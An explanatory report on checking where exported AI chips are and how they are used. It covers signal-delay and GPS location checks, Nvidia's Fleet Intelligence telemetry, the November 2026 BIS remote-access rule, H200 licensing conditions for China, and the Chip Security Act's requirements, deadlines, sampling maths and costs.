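GPS is far more precise than delay measurement, with an error of about 3 to 100 metres according to IAPS. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so its owner can feed it false signals. IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. GPS signals also often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Europe's Galileo satellites transmit signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the unsigned proposal suggests these as extra evidence near borders. The owner would have to install an antenna, and a determined cheat might record genuine signals and replay them elsewhere.

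Checking a chip's internet address is easier than timing a signal, because companies sell tables that match addresses to places, but addresses are also easy to disguise. An owner can send traffic through a rented server in Singapore, and websites will record a Singapore address wherever the chip is. A signal-delay check would include the extra travel time through the server.

Avellar and Grunewald note that delay checks can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A tracker hidden in the shipment could cover that period, because it has its own battery and radio. But the tracker stays with the box, so it is of little use once someone has unpacked the servers, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it in Malaysia and send the servers on.

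### Chips that can't answer

A chip can't respond to a landmark if it is switched off or disconnected, or if its owner's firewall blocks the challenge. Some data centres keep their computers off the internet for security. The Chip Security Act would let such sites use physical audits instead, according to CAIS Action Fund. Smuggled chips are also unlikely to respond, since their new owners have no reason to allow it. A delay check would therefore rarely locate a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, but it could show that an owner in Malaysia had stopped proving that it still had the chip.

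A single chip that stops responding may just be broken, but breakage is a less plausible explanation when many stop at once. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,400 chips, the number that the Malaysian shell company ordered, would replace about 11 a year. If 500 stopped responding in the same month and the owner said they were broken, an inspector should ask to see them.

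The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel think an attacker could extract the key, but a smuggler would have to do this for every chip it wanted to hide.

For chips that can't answer, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. If a tenth of the chips were missing, as in the earlier inspection example, ten requests would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. A courier could still bring a missing chip back before the deadline, since flying from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only an afternoon. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require the owner to use an established shipping company, whose records should show where it collected the chip.

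In a video inspection, an auditor directs a staff member with a camera through the data centre and asks them to open particular racks or hold up a code. This costs less than an in-person visit, but an owner might be able to fake the video with AI. The auditor can best guard against this by making requests the owner can't predict and checking the serial numbers on screen against the export records.

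## What designers and cloud operators learn after delivery

Once a chip is running, its designer and the data-centre operator can learn more than its location. The designer can receive regular reports if the owner installs the right software, and the operator knows who pays for the computing time. Both kinds of information became more important to export controls in November 2026, when BIS began to require suppliers and operators to know who rents large amounts of computing power, and Nvidia said it would make some foreign customers install its monitoring software.

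### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Nvidia's technical post presents it mainly as a way for operators with thousands of GPUs to find out which ones are overheating, failing or idle. The service keeps an inventory of the operator's chips, sends alerts when something goes wrong, and checks that the chips and their settings are genuine.

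The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, which streams measurements (telemetry) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent relies partly on Data Center GPU Manager, Nvidia's standard tool for reading a GPU's sensors and counters, which can report power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use, errors and traffic between GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent only reads data, and its source code is public, so an operator can see what it collects.

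The service uses attestation to check that a chip is genuine, and Nvidia's servers verify the signed replies. TecnoAndroid reports that the agent supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but that only the last two support attestation. The H100 and H200, which both feature in the Super Micro and Hao Global smuggling cases, are Hopper chips. For them, the service relies on what the server's software reports, so a dishonest owner could alter the agent to keep sending the serial numbers of H200s that had been removed from the building. The H100 location test suggests that Hopper chips can take part in a signed exchange, so Nvidia may be able to fix this with new software.

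The service can also estimate where a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* calls the location approximate, and The Decoder reported earlier that Nvidia's software infers location from network delay. But Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations for government audits. The estimate will be hard to fake only if the GPU itself signs the timed replies.

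The operator can see the results. Nvidia can too, because the data go to its cloud service. BIS would see them during an audit. TecnoAndroid describes the tool as a way for customers to prove to BIS what they have and where, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia would verify this. Neither describes a live feed to the government.

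### The requirement for foreign neoclouds

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control compliance programmes. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence service, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips are still there. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says the service currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

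That is a small number for this purpose, since Megaspeed alone may have imported about 92,000. The smaller figure also covers the whole service, so it doesn't show how many of the GPUs are in countries with a high risk of diversion, or how many of them Nvidia has checked against its sales records.

Nvidia has given no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and TechRadar notes that the company hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that switched off the agent. This would worry a company that wanted to grow, but not a front company that had already received all the chips it planned to divert. Nvidia will also have to decide how long a server can go without reporting before somebody visits. A week-long gap may be due to routine maintenance, but a week is also enough time to ship the server to another country.

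The requirement depends on what business the customer says it is in. Company-1, in the Super Micro case, allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, and Hao Global was in Texas, so it isn't clear that either would have counted as a foreign neocloud.

At least one reseller sees a commercial reason to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He said his company would embrace the tool if a promise to use it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks.

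### What power and activity data show about use

Telemetry can show how hard a chip is working and sometimes what kind of work it is doing. Suppose two customers each rent 512 H200s. One is training a language model. Its GPUs run near full power day and night for six weeks, exchange large amounts of data, and pause together whenever the program saves its progress. The other runs a chatbot. Its GPUs are busy in the afternoon and mostly idle at four in the morning, and they are less likely to speed up or slow down together.

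The "GPU utilisation" figure that many tools display is the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, so a tiny program that never stops can produce a reading of 100 percent. Power draw is more informative, because an H200 uses far more electricity when most of its multipliers are busy. Counters for the multipliers themselves and for traffic between GPUs are better still.

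Even these signals leave many cases unclear. A weather simulation can occupy hundreds of GPUs at steady, high power, as training can. A company that uses a finished model to summarise ten million documents may run GPUs at full power for a week. Some training methods have a model write many answers and then adjust it according to how good they were, so the same job alternates between the patterns of running a model and training one. A customer who wants to hide a training run can also add useless calculations or spread the work over several accounts.

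A classifier that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are secretly training large models, and its software labels 95 percent of each group correctly. It catches 19 of the 20, but it also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 28 percent of the flagged customers are secretly training large models. At 99 percent accuracy, the share rises to about two-thirds. A flag might justify asking a customer questions, but it would be a poor reason to cut off service automatically.

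A cloud operator can tell how much computing a customer did more easily than what kind it was. If a customer uses 1,000 GPUs at high power for a month, the operator can calculate the maximum number of operations the chips performed. A regulator who suspected a large training run could at least rule out customers who had used too few chips for one.

Measurements such as a GPU's temperature, power draw and memory use cannot distinguish a hospital from an army. A hospital might train a program to find tumours in X-rays, and an army might train the same program to find vehicles in drone pictures. Both would load images into the GPU, multiply matrices of the same sizes and adjust the same number of weights, so the measurements could be identical. The difference is in what the pictures show and how people use the answers. Even someone who saw the pictures might not be able to tell whether the customer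 was military, because a military hospital could also use X-rays.

### What a cloud operator knows about its customers

A cloud operator has information that no sensor on the chip can supply. To open an account, a business customer typically gives a company name, an address, a contact person and a means of payment. The operator can also record the IP addresses that people sign in from and how many hours each customer uses each chip.

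What else the operator sees depends on the service it sells:

| Service | What the customer gets | What the operator can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Whole servers | Machines on which the customer installs its own software | Number of servers, rental period, power draw and volume of network traffic |
| Managed computing | A system that runs the customer's programs on shared machines | All of the above, plus the size and length of each job and sometimes the software it uses |
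| Access to a finished model | Replies from a model that the operator runs | Which model the customer uses, how often, and possibly the questions and answers |

An operator that can read its customers' requests might find one asking for help with a weapons design. An operator that rents out a whole server may see only encrypted traffic and a power draw of 10 kilowatts. The largest training customers, which are the most important to check, often want whole servers, so the operator may know the least about them.

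Names and payment details can hide who is really using a cloud service, just as they can hide who is really buying chips. A Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore that pays from a Singapore bank account and signs in through a Singapore server. The customer may also be a reseller that rents the computing time to somebody else, in which case the operator's records identify only the reseller.

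Volume is harder to disguise. Renting 758 H200s for a month would cost about $1.6 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. An operator that receives such an order from a new company with five employees has good reason to ask who the company's investors are and who will use the results. The customer can split the order among several operators, but it can't easily train one large model on machines without fast connections to one another.

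### The US remote-access rule

BIS based its November 2026 rule on the size of the rental and the ownership of the customer. A supplier needs a licence for an advanced AI chip, or a computer that contains one, if it knows that the buyer's data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million of "aggregate TPP" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies have access to.

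National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832, would exceed the limit, as would 334 B200s. The 758 H200s would fit in 95 servers, which at 10 kilowatts each would need less than 1 megawatt, excluding cooling. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell to a data centre in Japan. The data centre plans to rent 100 eight-GPU H200 servers to a subsidiary of a Chinese company:

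800 chips × 15,832 = 12.67 million

The server maker needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the subsidiary rents only 90 servers, the total is 11.4 million and this part of the rule doesn't apply. But if the subsidiary rents ten more a year later, the Japanese operator needs a licence, even though it already owns the servers and doesn't move them. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The requirement applies to whoever has the hardware at that point, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

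The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres are on a common network and share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Counting linked sites together makes it hard to train one model across several of them without exceeding the limit. A Chinese company that only wants to run a finished model might still rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators, because each copy of the model can work alone.

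BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions for this control. Operators that supplied more than the permitted amount before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so, according to National Law Review, its terms don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre.

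#### What suppliers have to check

Under the rule, a supplier who wants to show that it lacked knowledge should obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, and must be able to give that information to BIS. The checks have to cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

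If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. According to National Law Review, for sales without a licence the supplier must also warn the recipient that it will need BIS's permission to change to a restricted use later.

The checks extend to a customer's customers. A data centre may rent to an American software company that then trains a model for a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that such indirect access counts too. An operator can ask its customer about such arrangements and put a promise in the contract, but its own records will probably show only the American company.

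The rule mostly applies regardless of what the chips compute, but it makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to display. A data centre can serve a Chinese shop above the limit if the chips do only this work and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The program may rank or filter existing material but may not generate anything new. To verify that, the operator would have to know what software the customer runs, and it often doesn't know this when it rents out whole servers.

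The new licence requirements for particular countries are simpler to apply, because they depend on where the chip goes. Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as well as the five countries mentioned earlier, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the rule came out.

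### The dispute over BIS's authority

Lawyers question whether BIS may regulate computing services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the agency power over the movement of goods, software and technology. In earlier guidance on cloud computing, which WilmerHale quotes, BIS wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). It reasoned that the cloud company ships nothing to the user.

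BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. If BIS needed that law, it is hard to see how it could do the same thing by rule ten months later. Nvidia says it will comply with the rule, but has also urged Congress to authorise it by statute.

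BIS can defend at least part of the rule as regulation of the chip itself. Export law has long restricted the sale of goods when the seller knows of a forbidden end use, and a data centre that serves a particular group of customers can be described as an end use. The argument is weaker when an operator bought its chips lawfully and only gives a new customer a password. BIS has to call this a "transfer (in-country)", although the chip has the same owner and stays in the same rack. WilmerHale adds that BIS doesn't clearly identify which prohibition operators would violate if they continued an existing service without a licence.

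A second dispute is over whether some past rentals needed a licence. BIS now says that its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies already covered rentals of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that reports itself may therefore confess to something a court would have found legal, but if it stays silent it may lose the credit that BIS gives for cooperation.

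Nvidia reportedly advised neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to 49 percent of their business, perhaps because a share below half could satisfy the older test. That share offers no protection under the new limit. In a data centre with 10,000 H200s, 49 percent is 4,900 chips with a total TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the amount that triggers the licence requirement.

### Conditions on H200 sales to China

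While BIS was considering how to limit remote access, the US government reopened direct sales of the H200 to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the chip to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent going to the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. BIS issued the licensing conditions in January 2026. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology said that the reopening and the growing interest in remote-access limits sent mixed signals about US aims.

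The licence file described at the start, with its laboratory test and list of foreign cloud customers, comes from these conditions. They also cap the total TPP of the exported chips at half that of the chips shipped to customers in the United States for use there, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If American customers received the equivalent of a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000.

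The Chinese recipient must vet its own customers and users so that no blacklisted company or foreign military gets access to the chips, even over a network, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to keep out the Chinese armed forces on behalf of the US government. It would have little commercial reason to screen carefully, and it might find it difficult to refuse a request from its own government.

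Some conditions cover what the chips produce. They limit the passing on of model weights and, according to the law firm Fenwick, also bar the recipient and any cloud customer from giving prohibited users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions close a loophole but are very hard to enforce. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who copies it can run it on another computer, and no record on the H200 will show who is using it.

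The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for transfers of these chips within China (Federal Register, 2026), so an approved buyer can't simply resell them or pass them on to another company.

BIS can check the chips' performance and export volume better than it can check who uses them. The laboratory test establishes the chip's performance before export, and Nvidia's sales records should show whether exports are within the volume limit. For the identity of the users, BIS receives a description of the recipient's procedures and the exporter's certifications. The description can show that the recipient has a screening department, but not whether that department turns away military contractors. BIS's inspectors would need the Chinese government's cooperation to check on site. The H200 belongs to the generation without Fleet Intelligence's attestation feature, which could otherwise help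 to show that the chips were still at the declared site.

Nvidia reportedly resisted several of the U.S. licensing terms, including the customer checks. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026) cites a February 2026 Reuters report in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had to comply with the terms. A month earlier, Nvidia had applauded the decision to let it sell to "approved commercial customers", Newsday reported.

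### Privacy and trade secrets

A regulator could learn more about end use if operators read their customers' files or if chips reported what programs they ran. Customers would have good reasons to object. A hospital can't let a foreign agency look through its patients' scans. An AI company's training data and model weights may be its most valuable property, and a competitor could even infer from its power consumption when a new model is nearly ready. Some of Nvidia's largest customers, including Amazon and Alphabet, also design rival chips and may not want Nvidia to know how they use its GPUs.

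Nvidia has objected to built-in controls, arguing that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A read-only agent whose code anyone can inspect is much less dangerous, but it still sends a detailed inventory of many companies' AI hardware to one cloud service, which a hostile government would like to break into.

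Most of the rules described here don't require anyone to see customers' data. To enforce the 12-million limit, BIS needs to know how many chips each customer can use and who owns the customer. An operator can get the number of chips from its billing records. It could keep detailed telemetry on its own computers, send Nvidia only each chip's identity and approximate location, and let an independent auditor examine a sample of the rest. The protected chip reports that CNAS proposed could reveal even less about a customer's work.

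This reply works for quantity and ownership but not for purpose. Some GPUs can already encrypt a customer's work so that even the operator can't read it, and customers with sensitive data have good reason to want this. The chip could sign a digest of the program it was running, and an auditor who had examined that program could confirm that the chip was running, for example, the hospital's image classifier. The auditor would still have to trust the customer about whose images the program was classifying.

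## Whether every exported chip could be tracked

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while the advanced AI chips outside the United States probably number in the millions. A location check that works on one rented GPU may fail at that scale, because someone has to follow up on every chip that doesn't respond to the check. Even so, Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on data-centre AI chips sent abroad.

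### How many chips there are

Chip designers usually report sales in dollars rather than chips per country, so outsiders have to estimate how many chips each country receives. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI's estimates that, over 2024 and 2025 combined, 275,000 Nvidia AI chips went to Malaysia and about 2 million advanced chips entered China through schemes that hid their destination. The China figure averages about a million a year, roughly seven times CNAS's central estimate for 2024. Either the two organisations count different chips or at least one of the estimates is far off.

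Licence records give a firmer number, but only for China. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). These are approvals, not deliveries, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Under the half-volume cap, exporters could have shipped them all only if American customers received the equivalent of about 1.76 million. Yearly shipments of all advanced AI chips are therefore likely to be in the millions, although none of these figures measures them directly.

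Even if all 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence were abroad, they would be only a tenth of one million exported chips. If they were all in Malaysia, they would be just over a third of the chips that arrived there in two years. Nvidia can check an even smaller share by attestation, because the service doesn't support attestation for the H100 and H200.

How a regulator could reach a chip depends mostly on whether it has already left the designer and whether it is online:

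| Chips | How a check could reach them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet exported | The designer installs the check before the sale | The new owner can still block the messages |
| Already abroad, online and able to sign a timed reply | The owner installs new software or firmware | A smuggler has no reason to install it |
| Offline, in storage or unable to sign a reply | Somebody visits and reads the chip's identifier | A visit covers one site on one day |

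The H100 and H200 probably belong in the second row, since an H100 has taken part in a timed exchange. Nvidia could encourage owners to install the check by including it in a driver they want anyway, but owners can keep running an old driver.

Chips made before a law required location checks would remain in use for years. Suppose exporters ship 1 million chips a year and each chip works for five years. A year after the requirement starts, only 1 million of the 5 million chips in use would have left the factory with a location check.

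### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips didn't end up with the Chinese military.

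ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the Super Micro indictment, unsealed a week earlier, prompted the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on the Chip Security Act. It describes the committee's text as light regulation because the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off and accepts some of their existing security practices.

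The latest detailed text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which proposed in June to add the Act to the House's annual defence bill. It covers chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and some related entries, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches.

The text also excludes chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys GPUs through a company in Texas, as Hao Global did, might get chips with no location check. Designers could close this gap by installing the same firmware on every chip, which may also be easier than maintaining two versions.

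#### Checks that would count

The Act is often called a tracking law, but it would accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another company that the Commerce Department considers reliable
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
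- any other method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which includes China

The department could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. A neocloud in Malaysia might have to let landmarks time its chips' replies, while an American cloud company with a data centre in Ireland could instead sign a statement certifying that it had continuous control of the chips there, including their repair and disposal. This is a sensible way to concentrate on risky buyers, but the statement would be only as accurate as the company's own inventory.

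The Act does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, and the initial requirement must rely on techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The first checks would therefore mostly use software, audits and keys that chips already have. Foundries have no duties under the Act unless they also design the chips.

A country-level check would be of little use for the H200s that the United States has licensed for China. These chips are supposed to be there, so confirming that one is in China wouldn't show whether the approved buyer still had it or had passed it to the army. To find that out, the department would need audits or a record of owners.

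#### Reports and records

The June text weakened the reporting duty. In the March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. In the June version, the rule "may include" this duty. Both versions would give companies reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism, and both extend the reports to evidence of tampering.

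If the department left this duty out, a designer that learned that 500 chips in Malaysia had stopped responding would have no obligation under the Act to report it. The ordinary rules on red flags would still apply to the designer's next sale to the same customer, but by then the chips might be in China.

The June text would also let the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, and make companies supply the information. This is close to a registry of owners. The department could include chips exported before the Act, because its power to verify owners and locations applies to any covered product that "has been exported". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory. That would help, because inspectors can't work out which company to visit from a location check unless somebody has recorded who holds the chip.

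#### The clause on kill switches

The June text says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a feature that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing disables it outside a permitted area.

This clause prevents the department from claiming that the Act obliges it to demand kill switches, but it does not ban them, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers. CSIS described the 2025 draft as prohibiting any feature that could disable a chip without due process, which would give owners more protection.

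#### Deadlines and status

Suppose the president signs the Act at the end of December 2026, with the June deadlines. The main steps would be:

- by late July 2027, a report to Congress on the mechanisms the department plans to use
- by late September 2027, draft rules
- by the end of December 2027, final rules and a mechanism for newly exported chips
- by the end of December 2028, a first review of stronger mechanisms
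- by the end of December 2030, any requirement to use those mechanisms, if the review finishes on time

Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. The June deadlines are upper limits, so the department could move faster. But an extra six months would give smugglers time to buy chips without the check, because they would know the start date.

By November 2026, the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to keep the Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.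 Unnamed people told Eastland that the bills had changed little.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. As of 4 December, it had not released or passed the final text of this one, so the bill's reporting duty may still differ from the June version.

### When chips stop answering

Smuggled chips usually stop responding, but so do some honest owners' chips, for instance during maintenance or after a firewall change. The following example uses assumed rates to show how the two can be mistaken for each other.

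Suppose landmarks regularly check a million exported chips. Smugglers divert 0.5 percent of them, all of which fall silent, and 2 percent of the remaining chips are silent for innocent reasons:

- diverted chips: 1,000,000 × 0.5% = 5,000
- innocent silent chips: 995,000 × 2% = 19,900
- all silent chips: 5,000 + 19,900 = 24,900

About one silent chip in five is diverted. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

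| Diverted | Silent for innocent reasons | Silent chips | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 24,900 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 6,990 | 72% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 20,490 | 2% |

A regulator can't easily change how many chips smugglers divert, but it can flag fewer chips that miss a check for innocent reasons. Owners could announce maintenance in advance, and a chip that missed one check could have a short grace period to pass another.

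The work of following up depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If the 24,900 silent chips are in groups of 100, there are 249 sites to contact. BIS made just over 1,500 end-use checks in 2023 for all kinds of goods, so visiting every site would take about a sixth of that capacity. If the silent chips are in groups of ten, there are 2,490 sites, and BIS would have to settle most cases by telephone or video.

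This illustration assumes that every diverted chip falls silent, although a chip might keep passing the check if a smuggler had stolen its key.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could instead choose chips at random from the export records and ask to see them. This works for offline chips too. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the sample has to be at least:

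n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share missing)

If 1 percent of exported chips are missing, inspectors would need to check 299 chips, picked at random from the list of exports, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 0.1 percent are missing, they would need to check 2,995. These numbers barely change with the length of the list, as long as it is much longer than the sample. About 300 chips are therefore enough to detect a 1 percent loss, whether exporters have shipped 50,000 chips or a million.

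At a single site, an inspector may have to sample nearly every chip. If one chip is missing from a data centre with 1,000, the inspector has to read 950 identifiers for a 95 percent chance of discovering the loss, so it would be simpler to read them all.

A random sample is better at measuring diversion than at finding diverted chips. If 1 percent of a million chips are missing, a sample of 300 will probably include only a few of the 10,000 missing chips. But if inspectors find all 300 chips in the sample, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the chips on the list are missing, a figure that criminal cases can't provide.

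Travel could be expensive, since 300 chips drawn from a worldwide list might be in a hundred data centres. Inspectors could instead choose 20 sites and read 15 chips at each. But chips from one site tend to disappear together, so those 300 readings would provide less information than 300 independent ones, and the inspectors would need a larger sample.

Both calculations assume that the owner can't prepare for the inspection. Rehman objects that the Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which a company might predict, and compares them unfavourably with short-notice nuclear inspections. The objection is sound, but the department could write rules that make the timing random, since random visits can also be periodic.

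### What tracking would cost

The June text orders the Commerce Department to analyse the cost of the mechanisms in its first assessment. The report isn't due until 210 days after the Act becomes law, so Congress would impose the requirement before seeing the department's figures.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This is plausible because one landmark can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling. The upper estimate for a worldwide network of landmarks is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip each year if the network covers a million chips.

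The landmarks may account for less than half of the expense. Designers also have to write and maintain the firmware, operators have to install it, and somebody has to investigate chips that stop responding. Assuming a visit costs $10,000, visiting the 249 sites in the earlier illustration would cost about $2.5 million, and visiting 2,490 sites would cost about $25 million, twice the upper estimate for the landmarks. The cost of the scheme therefore depends a good deal on how often honest owners' chips stop responding.

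Nvidia has already paid for some of the software, because it developed Fleet Intelligence for other reasons. A smaller designer would have to spread similar development costs over far fewer chips.

### The dispute over feasibility and need

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

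Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, gave a different account of Nvidia's position. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also has an interest in making the bill look practical. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The company's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that software can't establish roughly where a chip is.

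A better question is whether a worldwide system would be reliable. Trade associations want the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes mandatory. The campaign group calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test the system worldwide until companies have deployed it. Congress could avoid the problem by starting with a few thousand recent GPUs in Malaysia and Thailand and publishing how many honest owners fail the check. The June text would allow this, since it lets the department vary the mechanism by region.

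Nvidia has also questioned whether tracking is necessary. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in early October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million chips contradicts this if it is even roughly right. Nvidia's comparison also includes only known diversion, and one purpose of tracking is to discover more.

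Fernholz also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published weights of several leading Chinese models and found signs that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Chinese companies to buy. The weights can indicate the type of chip but not its location, so the developers may have rented the chips abroad.

### New security weaknesses

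Nvidia's argument against kill switches and backdoors applies less strongly to a location check that can't disable anything. But any new code that accepts messages from outside can contain a mistake, and every chip with that firmware would have the same mistake.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about temperature and power consumption, so adding location would require little technical change. This is partly convincing, but operators can collect temperature readings on a computer in the same building, whereas a location check requires a message to travel between the chip and a landmark outside.

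Under the June text, the Act doesn't direct the department to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and the department must consider new vulnerabilities when it reviews stronger mechanisms. Whether these provisions protect chips depends on who tests the firmware. An independent laboratory could examine the code before designers install it on a million chips, and owners might trust its findings more than an assurance from Nvidia or the government.

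The central record of chips could be a bigger security risk than the check itself. A thief or hostile government that obtained the complete list would learn where the world's largest AI data centres were and who ran them. The department could reduce the damage from a leak by storing only each chip's country or region for routine checks and leaving exact addresses with the companies.

### Foreign buyers' distrust

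The chip industry fears that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to the US government. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, says that the opponents worried about lost exports include the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would bear those losses.

Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued the opposite in a letter to congressional leaders, saying that better verification would lead to faster export approvals, access to new markets and larger contracts. They acknowledged that they would benefit, because they develop location technology. Their argument is most plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where buyers now need licences. Under the June text, the department would recommend looser controls for countries that receive chips with these mechanisms. Buyers in Japan, who can already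 get chips more easily, would gain less.

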